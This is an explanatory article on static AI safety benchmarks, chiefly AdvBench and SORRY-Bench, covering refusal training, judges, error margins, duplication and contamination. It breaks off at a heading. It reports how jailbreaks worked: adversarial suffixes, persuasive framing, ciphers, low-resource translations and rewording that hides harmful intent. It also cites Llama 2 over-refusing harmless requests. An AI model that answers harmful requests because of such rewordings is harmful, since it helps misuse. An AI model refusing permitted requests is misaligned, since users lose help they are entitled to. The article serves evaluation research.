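# AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and SOSBench: static safety benchmarks and their limits

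## How a fixed list of harmful requests measures refusal

A static safety benchmark is a fixed, published list of harmful requests that researchers give to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to see how many it refuses. Each request is called an item, and later models are tested on the same items. The result is a single percentage. Well-known examples are AdvBench (2023) with 520 items, SORRY-Bench (2024) with 440 and SOSBench (2025) with 3,000.

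### How chat models learn to refuse

After its first round of training, on enormous amounts of text, a model will try to continue almost anything, including harmful requests. It learns to refuse in later training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages of this later training at OpenAI.

In the supervised stage, developers give a model a prompt on a sensitive topic, along with the company's written policy for that topic, and have it reason over the policy before answering. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out the unsafe answers. The model in training then learns from the remaining examples with the policy text removed, so it learns to give policy-guided answers without seeing the policy. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring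 replies more likely. For OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3, the score depended on whether the model had correctly refused.

Training like this teaches a model to either answer a request or refuse it, and small changes in wording can change which it does. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two requests for the same technical information about pyrotechnics. The model answered the neutral-sounding one in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

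With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI moved to what it calls safe-completions. The reward became r = h × s, where h grades how helpful the reply is and s grades how well it keeps to the policy, both from 0 to 1. A plainly unsafe reply has s = 0, so its reward is zero however helpful it is. A curt refusal is safe but has a low h, so the model gets a higher reward by explaining itself, offering a harmless alternative, or answering only in general terms. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes refusal as the most common form of safety training to date, with a growing line of research moving in the same direction as OpenAI. Benchmarks that score every reply yes or no may not fit this approach, because a strict grader might fail a broad overview with no working detail even though such a reply can be exactly what the new training aims for.

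### From one request to a percentage

To test a model on one item, such as a request for help with fraud, the tester sends the request as the only message in a new conversation and saves the reply. The tester also chooses the model's settings, which differ between benchmarks. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) mostly ran models at a temperature of 0.7, which lets replies vary between runs. *SOSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) set the temperature to 0 where the provider allowed it, which removes most of that variation, and limited ordinary models to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

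The request and the reply then go to a judge: the person, rule or model that decides whether the reply is a refusal. The judge returns 1 if the model gave the harmful help and 0 if it did not. The tester does this for every item, adds up the ones and divides by the number of items:

rate = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

where n is the number of items and each J is one verdict. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 30% on SORRY-Bench, which means that about 132 of its 440 replies gave substantial help.

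Xie and colleagues classify a reply as a refusal or fulfilment by its content. A reply that opens with an apology but then supplies the help counts as fulfilment, while one that cheerfully agrees but delivers nothing usable counts as a refusal. Nonsense also counts as a refusal, so a model too weak to follow the request scores the same as one that declined it.

Judges come in several kinds:

- People are the standard against which researchers check every other judge, but they are slow and expensive.
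- A keyword rule searches the reply for stock phrases of apology, which costs almost nothing and goes wrong on replies that apologise and then help.
- A prompted model is a general-purpose model with written instructions for grading; it copes better with mixed replies, but its verdicts can shift when the company behind it updates it.
- A fine-tuned model has had extra training on human verdicts, so that even a small one can be cheap and accurate (in Xie and colleagues' comparison, such judges agreed with people far more often than keyword matching did).

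SORRY-Bench reports a fulfilment rate, the share of harmful requests that the model substantially answers. SOSBench reports a policy-violation rate, the share of replies that the judge finds to contain disallowed content. An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests answered when someone is trying to make the model comply, usually with a jailbreak, which is a rewording or addition meant to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. All three rates are calculated the same way, and lower means safer, but they count different things.

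Scores from different benchmarks can't be compared directly. GPT-4o, for example, had a fulfilment rate of 30% on SORRY-Bench and a policy-violation rate of 38% on SOSBench, but the eight-point gap has no clear meaning because the requests, judges and model versions all differed. SORRY-Bench used a small fine-tuned model as its judge, with a definition of fulfilment, while SOSBench used GPT-5 with a detailed written policy. SORRY-Bench tested the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, and SOSBench tested the November release.

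*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same kind of quantity and each measures its own quantity validly. It also argues that many published comparisons fail one condition or the other. For instance, some studies allow one attempt per request, while others allow many and keep the most successful. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the same model would have an attack success rate of 5% with one attempt per request and 64% with twenty.

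HarmBench is a set of 400 harmful requests. Its makers applied 16 attack methods to them and graded the replies with their own classifier. HELM Safety, a public suite of safety tests run at Stanford, uses the same requests without attacks and a different judge, according to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page. A "HarmBench score" could come from either procedure, and the version with attacks is the harder test.

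### How much of a score is chance

Nobody can ask a model every harmful question, so the tester treats the rate on the list as an estimate of the rate on all requests of that sort. If the items are independent draws from that larger pool, the standard error of the estimate (its typical distance from the true value) is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the measured rate and n the number of items. For a rate of 30% on 440 items this gives √(0.3 × 0.7/440), or about 2.2 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends roughly two standard errors each way, so the result is 30%, give or take about 4 points. More items help, but slowly: it takes four times as many to halve the error. Jiang and colleagues print a margin of 1.5 points beside GPT-4.1's 50.3% on their 3,000 items, and that is a 90% range; the 95% range would be 1.8. Going the other way, a single SORRY-Bench category has ten items, and a 30%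 rate on ten items has a standard error of 14 points. Category scores for a single model are hints at best.

For a perfect score, the formula gives an error of zero, as if 520 refusals in a row proved that the model never fails. A better approach is to find the highest true failure rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% with n = 520 gives a p of just under 0.6%. So a model with a perfect score on 520 items could still be answering about one such request in 175. At that rate, a service that received a million of them would answer nearly 6,000.

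Both calculations need the items to be independent, and near-duplicates are not. Suppose that 520 items were 52 requests in ten wordings each, and that the model treated all ten alike. Zero failures would then be compatible with a true failure rate of 5.6%, about ten times the rate for 520 independent items. If the 440 items in the other example came in pairs that the model treated alike, the margin would grow from 4 points to 6. Real lists fall between full independence and full duplication, because models do not treat every rewording alike.

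A more basic problem is that these lists are not random samples. Researchers wrote the items, borrowed them from older lists or had a model generate them, and they often don't say clearly what larger set of requests the items are supposed to represent. Chouldechova and colleagues focus mostly on this sort of problem and on faulty judges, and they seem right to do so. A judge that misreads one reply in ten will still do so on a longer list.

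### Why fixed lists became standard, and who uses them

A fixed list still has considerable advantages. It is easy to rerun, because testing another model only requires sending it the existing requests and grading the replies. SORRY-Bench's small judge can grade a full set in about ten seconds on one graphics processor. Every model faces the same items, so a difference between two models cannot come from one of them getting easier requests. Anyone can also download the list and check a published figure, if the settings and the judge are public too. Experts who probe a model by hand may well find worse problems, but they will not ask the next model the same questions in the same way.

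These advantages depend on people using the same lists, which developers mostly have not done. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024, 59 of them in 2024 alone. They defined safety broadly, including social bias and moral values as well as harmful requests. To see which datasets developers used, they started from the 50 highest-ranked models on a public leaderboard in July 2024, which came from 29 releases.

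Thirteen of the 29 releases, including GPT-4o's, came with no safety results. Of the other 16, 11 used private test data. Together, the releases used 14 open datasets, six of which appeared only once. The two used most often were TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods (eight releases), and BBQ, which tests for social bias (six). Neither measures refusal. Independent test suites were not much more consistent. Nine popular ones used 26 safety datasets between them, 17 of which appeared in only one suite.

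That was 2024, and all of those models are now old. The pattern had changed little by the time of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which looked at seven prominent models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 among them. Nearly all the developers published results on the same few tests of mathematics, science and programming. In the matching table of nine safety and responsibility benchmarks most cells were empty. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two, and GPT-5.2 the only one with a score on StrongREJECT, another list of harmful requests. The report adds that the companies do test safety internally; they rarely publish the results in a form that allows comparison. (AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and SOSBench were not in the table, so it is no guide to how often developers run those.)

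The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) compares AI companies by their models' HELM Safety scores, where 1 is perfect. In November 2025, the averages for six models ranged from 0.84 to 0.98. These averages obscure most of the difference between the companies. All six models scored at least 0.92 on SimpleSafetyTests, a short list of blunt requests, but their scores on HarmBench ranged from 0.40 to 0.98.

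### Saturation, non-adaptivity and contamination

Saturation is the state in which nearly all models pass nearly all items, so that scores no longer tell them apart. SimpleSafetyTests was close to it in those November results. (People use the word loosely. Stanford AIMS marks HarmBench as saturated, despite the wide spread of scores just described.)

A fixed list of requests is a non-adaptive test, meaning that it stays the same however the model responds. A person who is refused harmful help can rephrase the request, add a cover story or try again later, but the test continues with the next request on the list. Adding jailbreaks makes the test harder, but it is still non-adaptive if the jailbreaks are also fixed in advance.

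Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts both exact copies and items with changed wording or punctuation as contamination. It also describes the common protection of publishing a test's questions and keeping the answers secret. This doesn't work for a list of harmful requests, because everyone already knows that the right answer is to refuse.

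Each of these faults can produce a reassuring score, so they can look alike, but they are separate problems. A new, unpublished list has no contamination, but every current model will pass it if its requests are crude enough. If a list leaks into one developer's training data but not another's, one score rises for the wrong reason while the others stay spread out, so the list is contaminated but not saturated. Harder items address saturation for a while, and new or secret items address contamination until they leak. Neither addresses non-adaptivity, which is present from the start. A model that refuses all 520 items on a new, difficult and secret list has still refused each of them only once.

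## AdvBench: 520 requests written to test an attack

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built AdvBench to test an automated attack, which they presented in July 2023 in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The attack searched for text that made models comply when added to a harmful request. To measure how often it worked, they needed many requests that chat models normally refuse, but existing benchmarks for attacks on language models covered other tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative.

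### Strings and behaviours

The benchmark has two parts. One part, the harmful strings, consists of 500 short texts, averaging 16 tokens, with content such as threats, discriminatory remarks and misinformation. An attack succeeds on a string only if the model outputs exactly that text, so this part measures how precisely an attacker can control a model.

The harmful behaviours are instructions on the same themes, including fraud, hacking and incitement to violence. An attack succeeds here if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction, even if the result is poor. Zou and colleagues accepted that a person might have to judge this. Their paper reports 500 behaviours, but the released file has 520. In later papers, "AdvBench" usually refers to these 520 instructions.

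A language model wrote most of them. The team wrote 50 behaviours by hand, showed five of these at random to an open chat model without the usual refusals, and asked it for ten more. They repeated this until they had enough, which at ten a time means about fifty rounds. Every round drew on the same 50 examples, and the paper's description mentions no step for removing repeats. (*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, a review of prompt sets from May 2026, calls the 520 items hand-curated, which does not fit the original account.)

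Zou and colleagues observed that most models with safety training try to avoid the kind of output AdvBench was meant to elicit, and will not produce it when someone asks directly. The items are therefore requests that models of 2023 already refused, and the benchmark measured how far the attack could overcome those refusals. Zou and colleagues wrote that their goal was "not to open a debate about what should not be 'allowable' content", and they expected that the list might have to change as developers changed their minds about what to prohibit.

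### The results in 2023

On Vicuna, a small open chat model, the attack produced 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. It also produced 88 of 100 harmful strings word for word, where the best earlier method managed 25. Text that the team had found using open models then turned out to work on commercial ones too. The paper's introduction gives success rates of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 2.1% for Claude. The detailed results, from 388 of the behaviours, are more uneven:

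| Model | Request alone | Request with added text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |

These figures differ slightly from the 84% in the paper's introduction, and a third passage gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. The well-known 2.1% is for Claude 2 alone. The counting also favored the attack, because a request counted as answered if any of several added texts worked. No single text succeeded on more than 34.5% of requests to GPT-4. For PaLM 2, the team checked eight replies to each request and counted a success if any of them complied.

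These results are now historical. The team warned the companies before publishing and expected the printed examples to stop working. They also suspected that the attack did well against GPT-3.5 partly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, which made the two models similar.

The middle column is more relevant to later work. Neither PaLM 2 nor Claude 2 answered any of the unmodified requests. Under attack, PaLM 2 answered two thirds of the same requests and Claude 2 almost none. A tester who had only the results for unmodified requests could not have told the two models apart.

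### How a list of targets became a safety score

AdvBench's 520 harmful requests are free to use, so anyone can send them to a model without the attack and count the refusals. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, numerous studies have reused AdvBench as a refusal benchmark, and one pair of researchers made a separate test from the 129 items that ask for working code. SOSBench's makers reused AdvBench items as templates.

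Researchers still use AdvBench. *Safety Offset Learning* (October 2026) uses 100 of its requests to check whether a small Llama model still refuses after further training. *For Research Purpose Only* (November 2026) described a 50-item subset as still the most common benchmark in work on black-box jailbreaks, where the attacker sees only the model's replies. Newer datasets have also borrowed from AdvBench. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that over 5,700 papers had cited AdvBench, HarmBench or four of their main descendants.

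Golchin and Wetter also report recent scores. They removed near-duplicates from AdvBench and sent the remaining 207 items, unmodified, to ten models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered none of them. GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2 answered one each, GPT-4o mini two, Gemini 3 Pro four and Claude Sonnet 3.7 five. The ten models answered 3.86% of the items on average, but nearly three quarters of those answers came from a fast, non-reasoning version of Grok 4 (17.87%) and Llama 3.3 70B (10.14%). The other eight averaged 1.3%.

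The list is saturated for most of these models. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 differ by a single reply. Scores like these also don't show much progress, since GPT-3.5 already scored 1.8% in 2023 (with a different judge and more of the list), and the attack then succeeded against it on most of the requests.

A low score on the unmodified requests therefore means that a model has had some refusal training and recognises a blunt request. This is useful to know about an unfamiliar model, but it is an easy standard to meet. A high score is more informative. For example, Grok 4 answered 37 requests that nearly every other model refused, and its developer would want to know why.

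### Counting near-duplicates

The earlier calculations of chance error assumed that the items were independent. Golchin and Wetter used a standard measure of text similarity to test how much AdvBench's items repeat each other.

First, a small language model turns each request into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The similarity of two requests is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors a and b:

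similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and lower values mean that the texts have less in common. The 520 items form 134,940 pairs. The researcher picks a threshold and counts an item as a duplicate if its similarity to at least one other item reaches that threshold, and as unique otherwise.

At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's items were near-identical to another item. At 0.99, where the texts are almost exact copies, the figure was still over 11%. At 0.85, only about 11% of the items were unique. Golchin and Wetter ran the same test on 520 items from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and nearly 94% were unique at 0.85.

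The share of AdvBench that counts as unique depends heavily on the threshold, which has no agreed value. It is about 11% at 0.85, a little under 55% at 0.95 and a little under 89% at 0.99. Each group of duplicates still tests something once, so a figure of 11% unique does not mean the other 89% is waste. Golchin and Wetter used 0.9 for their own experiments and kept one item from each group, which left 207 items, or 40% of the list.

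The similarity score also reflects both subject and phrasing, so two requests about different crimes can score high because they open with the same words, and two requests for the same thing can score lower because they are worded differently. Golchin and Wetter chose a similarity model that they expected to be less affected by shared openings, but no model removes the problem entirely.

The mathematics problems are not an ideal comparison either. Golchin and Wetter call them a lenient one, because nobody expects school problems to be especially varied. But a typical GSM8K problem is a story of several sentences with its own characters and objects, while an AdvBench item is one short instruction, and that difference probably explains some of the gap between 11% and 94%. HarmBench is a closer match because its requests are also short instructions. About 84% of the 200 that Golchin and Wetter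 tested were unique at 0.85. A smaller set has fewer chances for a match, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) used a simpler check that needs no threshold. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, they counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520 items. A model that has learned to refuse that one request gets almost 5% of the benchmark right.

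The repeats also make a perfect score weaker evidence of safety. If AdvBench has 207 distinct requests and a model treats all versions of each one alike, the 0.6% limit calculated earlier for 520 independent items rises to 1.4%. For the popular 50-item subset, the limit is 5.8% even if all 50 items are distinct. Golchin and Wetter warn that they may not be, because a small sample can easily include several items from one group.

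### Openly criminal wording

AdvBench's requests also tend to be openly harmful. Golchin and Wetter looked at the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench combined, leaving out common instruction verbs such as "write" and "create". Phrases about stealing information, committing identity theft and not getting caught stood out. They argue that real attackers hide what they want, so a test full of such language measures whether a model reacts to alarming words.

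The frequency count is only suggestive, because it does not give the share of items that contain such phrases, and it combines the two datasets, so we can't tell which is worse. *Behind the Mask* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of disguised requests, also describes AdvBench's requests as generally more direct in their harmful intent. The claim about real attackers has weaker support. Golchin and Wetter cite earlier work on security and deception rather than a sample of actual misuse, and some people surely do ask bluntly, at least the first time.

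When Golchin and Wetter removed the openly criminal wording from AdvBench requests but kept the harmful aim, the average share that the ten models answered rose from about 4% to about 88%. It is hard to say how much of this increase comes from the wording alone, because the rewriting changed more than individual words. The same model rewrote the requests and graded the replies, although Golchin and Wetter did compare its grading with people's.

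Both authors work for Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI models and stands to gain if developers decide that the free public datasets are not good enough. This is a reason for some caution about the broader conclusions. It is less of a concern for the duplication figures, which anyone can check because AdvBench and the similarity model are both public.

### What the successors were meant to repair

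Complaints about AdvBench began well before 2026. Three datasets from early 2024 were each meant to fix some of its faults, and all three borrowed from it or were modeled on it.

Zou and Wang worked on both AdvBench and HarmBench. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) were mainly worried that nobody could compare one attack with another. They found at least nine different test procedures in earlier papers. Changing only the length of the reply that the judge sees could move an attack success rate by up to 30%. They fixed that length at 512 tokens and released a trained judge to replace the keyword matching that many papers had used.

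They also set aside 410 of their 510 requests (the 400 text requests described earlier plus 110 that come with an image) as a test set and told developers not to tune attacks or defences on it. AdvBench has no such division, so a researcher can adjust an attack until it works on the same requests that produce the published score.

Another worry was that many requests in older sets could be answered without a model. A HarmBench author searched Google for answers to 20 random AdvBench requests and found them for half. The same author found none for 20 HarmBench requests that come with a specific background text. This was one person and a small sample, but it matters for interpreting failures, because a model that repeats what is already on the first page of search results has broken its rules without adding much danger.

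In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) criticized many existing datasets for containing duplicates and requests that no model could fulfil. They compiled 100 distinct requests in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Eighteen came from AdvBench, 27 came from HarmBench and a related competition, and 55 were new.

Chao and colleagues' most useful addition was a second list, of 100 harmless requests on the same subjects. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. On the harmless list, Vicuna refused 9% of requests and Llama 2 refused more than 60%. They intended the list as a quick check, and some of its requests are borderline, but a refusal rate that high suggests that Llama 2's good safety scores come partly from refusing too readily.

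StrongREJECT was a response to inflated claims about jailbreaks. Souly and colleagues noticed that many papers reported success rates near 100% when the replies were often vague or incoherent. They assembled 313 requests, about a tenth of them from AdvBench, and checked that each was distinct, answerable and specific enough to grade. Their judge gives each reply a score instead of a simple yes or no:

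score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two are scores from 1 to 5, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A reply that does not refuse but gets 2 for being specific and 3 for being convincing scores (0.25 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.38. A keyword judge would count the same reply as a complete success. Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks that overcome a model's refusals tend to make its answers worse, so judges that check only for refusal overstate the danger.

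HarmBench counts a clear attempt to answer a harmful request as a successful attack even if the content is wrong, in order to measure a model's safeguards separately from its skill. StrongREJECT gives no credit for a useless answer, because an attacker gets nothing from it. HarmBench's rule seems better for finding weak safeguards, which may matter more once the model improves. To estimate the harm that a present model could do, StrongREJECT's rule seems better.

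The choice of requests and judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. In 2023, Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded on 56% of AdvBench behaviours against the smallest Llama 2 chat model when they searched for a separate attack text for each request. For the same attack and model, Mazeika and colleagues reported about 32% on HarmBench. Chao and colleagues reported 3% on JailbreakBench, and they attribute their lower figures mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge.

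The newer lists did less to fix blunt wording. When Golchin and Wetter sent StrongREJECT's requests unmodified to ten models, the average rate was 3.54%, slightly lower than for AdvBench. This is unsurprising because Souly and colleagues had deliberately picked requests that leading models already refused. HarmBench's standard requests were harder for the models, with an average rate of 10.55% and a range from 0.5% to 36%.

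*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) also focuses on attacks, applying published jailbreaks to requests from AILuminate, a safety test set from the industry consortium MLCommons. It uses about 15 requests to choose the settings for each attack and leaves those requests out of the final results.

### The case for still using AdvBench

Some of AdvBench's faults matter much less when it is used for its original purpose, testing attacks. A tester wants requests that models refuse almost every time, and blunt wording helps with that. Any harmful answers must then be due to the attack, which makes GPT-3.5's jump from 1.8% to 86.6% easy to interpret. The duplicates are still a nuisance, because an attack that works on one bomb request will probably work on many of the other 23.

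Researchers usually keep using AdvBench so that they can compare new attacks with old ones, whose published results are often on AdvBench. This is a fair reason but a weaker one than it sounds, because the earlier papers used different judges, reply lengths and numbers of attempts. *For Research Purpose Only* handles this sensibly by using two judges on the 50-item subset and then repeating the test on 80 requests from HarmBench.

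AdvBench also remains useful as a quick check for serious damage to a model's refusals, which further training can weaken. A model that has lost its refusals will answer even the crudest requests. The 100 requests in *Safety Offset Learning* are a reasonable choice for this check because they take little compute to run and a model with working refusals should answer very few of them.

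## SORRY-Bench: 440 requests in 44 balanced categories

AdvBench has no categories, so nothing stopped 24 of its 520 requests from asking for much the same thing. Xie and colleagues built SORRY-Bench the other way round. They first drew up a taxonomy, the list of harm categories by which a benchmark sorts its items, and then collected ten requests for each category. (The name comes from the apology that opens many refusals.)

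SORRY-Bench found that earlier datasets, taken together, contained many requests about fraud, hacking, sexual content and social stereotypes, but less than a third as many about self-harm as about fraud. Because every item counts equally, handling fraud well raises a model's score much more than handling self-harm badly lowers it.

### Merging ten datasets

The ten source datasets included AdvBench, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and SimpleSafetyTests. Several used broad categories, such as "illegal activities". Xie and colleagues objected that the law differs between countries and changes over time. Hate speech, for instance, can be a crime in Germany but is often constitutionally protected in the United States. SORRY-Bench merged the existing taxonomies and split the vague categories into narrower ones, such as fraud and crimes against animals.

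They then tested the draft taxonomy by having GPT-4 sort 3,656 requests from the ten datasets into its categories and put anything doubtful under "Others". Four of the authors read the requests in "Others" and decided whether to add a category or divide an existing one. They repeated this until all four agreed that the taxonomy needed no further change. The method is thorough, but it can only find kinds of harm that were already in a dataset.

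The final 44 categories fall into four domains: hate speech (5 categories), help with crimes and civil wrongs (19), potentially inappropriate topics such as fake news and political persuasion (15), and advice that a model may not be qualified to give, for example on medicine or law (5).

Nine researchers collected the requests, taking about five categories each. They could pick requests from the sorted pool and edit them, or write new ones with the help of search engines and AI assistants. Under their guidelines, the requests had to be specific, phrased as instructions, and varied in theme and length. Refusal also had to be the only safe reply. Otherwise, a model could answer some requests harmlessly, and a yes-or-no verdict would be hard to interpret.

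Only 26 of the 440 requests are identical to earlier ones. Xie and colleagues also ran a looser check, using the Jaccard index, which compares the sets of words A and B in two requests:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity between two requests is the number of words they share, divided by the number of different words in both together. The average similarity between a SORRY-Bench request and its closest earlier match was 44.5%, and 75 requests scored above 80%, so most of the wording is new. It is harder to tell whether the content is equally new, because a thorough paraphrase of an old request shares few words with it. The check also compares SORRY-Bench with other lists, so it doesn't detect repetition within SORRY-Bench, which is what Golchin and Wetter tested for in AdvBench.

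### The first version and the current one

The first version, from June 2024, had 450 requests in 45 categories. According to the dataset card for the March 2025 release, SORRY-Bench (2025), the team dropped the category "Impersonation" because its definition was ambiguous and most models more or less fulfilled such requests.

Dropping a category that most models fail makes their scores look slightly better. A model that answers 30% of the requests on the present list would have answered 31.6% of those on the old one if it also answered all ten impersonation requests. The difference is small, but the two versions are easy to confuse. The SORRY-Bench website still described 45 categories in mid-2025.

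Anyone who wants the requests must accept a licence that forbids passing them on. This should slow contamination, but the paper prints one request from every category, so a tenth of the list is on the open web. Xie and colleagues saw contamination as a possible problem and suggested a private set of requests as a future remedy.

### Twenty rewordings of every request

The 440 base requests are all plain English instructions. Xie and colleagues also rewrote each of them in 20 ways, which gives another 8,800 prompts in four groups:

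- six writing styles, including slang, misspellings, technical vocabulary and questions
- five kinds of persuasive framing, taken from earlier research on jailbreaks
- four codes and ciphers
- translations into Chinese, French, Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi

GPT-4 wrote the first two groups, and Google Translate produced the translations. The researchers converted coded or foreign-language replies into plain English before judging them, and the judge compared every reply with the original request.

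Running the full set on every model would have taken too much computing, so SORRY-Bench ran it on eight. The table gives each model's fulfilment rate on the plain requests and the change in percentage points, from lowest to highest, for three kinds of rewording.

| Model | Plain requests | Persuasive framing | Codes and ciphers | Malayalam, Tamil, Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | +37 to +64 | −16 to −14 | +20 to +22 |
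| Gemma 7B | 18% | +49 to +67 | −18 | +55 to +60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +23 to +38 | −22 to −20 | +27 to +38 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | +52 to +65 | −30 to +16 | −4 to +1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | +27 to +45 | −35 to −32 | +22 to +34 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | +22 to +42 | −34 to −30 | −27 to −20 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | +5 to +22 | −67 to −65 | −58 to −28 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | 0 to +23 | −68 to −67 | −53 to −24 |

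Persuasive framing had the most consistent effect. Xie and colleagues report an increase of 5 to 66 points in their summary, though their detailed results run from 0 to 67. Mistral 7B and OpenChat rose least, but they already answered two thirds of the plain requests and had little room to rise. GPT-4o was in the middle of the group on plain requests, but with the most effective framing it answered 95% of them, more than any of the other seven models did with the same framing.

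Those figures may be somewhat too high. Xie and colleagues noticed that replies to persuasive prompts sometimes looked helpful but contained nothing that met the request, which makes such replies hard to judge.

Coded text had the opposite effect. Seven of the eight models dropped to a fulfilment rate of 5% or less, because most of them could not read the text and produced nonsense, which counts as refusal. Mistral 7B, which fulfilled 67% of the plain requests, fulfilled 2% or less in each of the four codes. GPT-4o, the exception, could apparently follow two of the codes. Its rate rose by 12 and 16 points on those and fell by 20 and 30 points on the other two.

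The same pattern appears in the translated requests. Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat struggled with Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi, and their safety scores improved. Gemma 7B handled these languages better, and its fulfilment rate rose from 18% to between 73% and 78%.

The fulfilment rate therefore depends on both a model's ability to answer and its willingness to do so. This matters less for large models given plain English, but a very small model, or one damaged by careless training, could look safe because its replies are useless. A model that learns a new language may also seem to become less safe, because it starts to fulfil harmful requests in that language even though it is no more willing to help. A tester could check for this by sending harmless requests in the same code or language. If the model fails those too, its low score is weak evidence of safety.

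Most changes in writing style had smaller effects. Technical vocabulary raised the rate for all eight models, by 8 to 19 points. Phrasing the request as a question lowered it for six of them, by up to 13 points. Role play raised the rate by 30 points for Mistral 7B and lowered it by 4 for Llama 3 8B.

Xie and colleagues meant the rewordings to represent what an average ill-intentioned user might try, and left determined attackers for later work. The rewordings are fixed in advance, so the test does not adapt to the model being tested.

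### Comparing judges with people

To choose a judge, six of the authors labelled replies by hand. For each of the 440 requests, they took eight replies to the plain version and eight to reworded versions, all from different models. The 7,040 labels took about 50 hours. They marked 30.4% of replies as fulfilling the request and the rest as refusals, then used 2,640 labels to train judges and 4,400 to test them.

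Simple agreement would be a poor way to compare the judges. Nearly 70% of the replies were refusals, so a judge that called everything a refusal would agree with people almost 70% of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of replies on which the judge and the people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Xie and colleagues multiply kappa by 100.

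SORRY-Bench uses a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B as its judge, a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The judge's published error rates imply that it agreed with people on about 91.8% of replies, compared with about 56.0% expected by chance. Kappa is then (0.918 − 0.560) / (1 − 0.560), or about 0.81.

| Judge | Kappa (× 100) | Refusals it recognised | Fulfilments it recognised | Time per pass |
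|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned | 83.8 | 95.0% | 89.0% | 112 seconds |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 81.0 | 91.1% | 93.4% | 11 seconds |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 78.9 | 96.5% | 79.6% | 260 seconds |
| HarmBench's classifier | 52.5 | 97.2% | 48.5% | 16 seconds |
| Keyword matching | 37.3 | 74.5% | 65.9% | almost none |

The six people agreed with one another more than any judge agreed with them. Their average kappa was 90.5 on 100 replies that they all labelled. Asking a judge to reason before deciding usually lowered its agreement with the human labels. GPT-4o's kappa fell to 74.9, and it took about 20 minutes. Llama 3 8B's kappa fell to −50.8, far below chance, because it kept responding to the harmful request and refusing to give a verdict.

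The comparison favours the fine-tuned judges because they had trained on labelled replies to the same 440 requests that Xie and colleagues tested them on, while HarmBench's classifier had not. The Mistral judge's 81.0 is a fair guide to how it handles new replies to SORRY-Bench, but it might do much worse on another set of requests.

Two judges with similar kappas can also give quite different scores. GPT-4o misses a fifth of the fulfilments, while the Mistral judge misses fewer but wrongly flags more refusals as fulfilments. On replies like those in the labelled set, 30.4% of which people marked as fulfilments, these error rates imply a score of about 35% from the Mistral judge and 27% from GPT-4o. The choice of judge alone would cause this eight-point gap, which is twice the 4-point margin of chance error calculated earlier for 440 items.

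The errors can't be spread evenly across models. If the Mistral judge wrongly flagged 9% of every model's refusals as fulfilment, no model could score much below 9%, but Claude 2.1 scored 5%. Flat refusals are presumably easy to recognise, so most of the errors probably occur on ambiguous replies. Xie and colleagues describe a long bulleted answer that counted as fulfilment although it avoided the harmful part of the request, and misinformation that counted as a refusal because it ended with a disclaimer.

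### Results for 56 models

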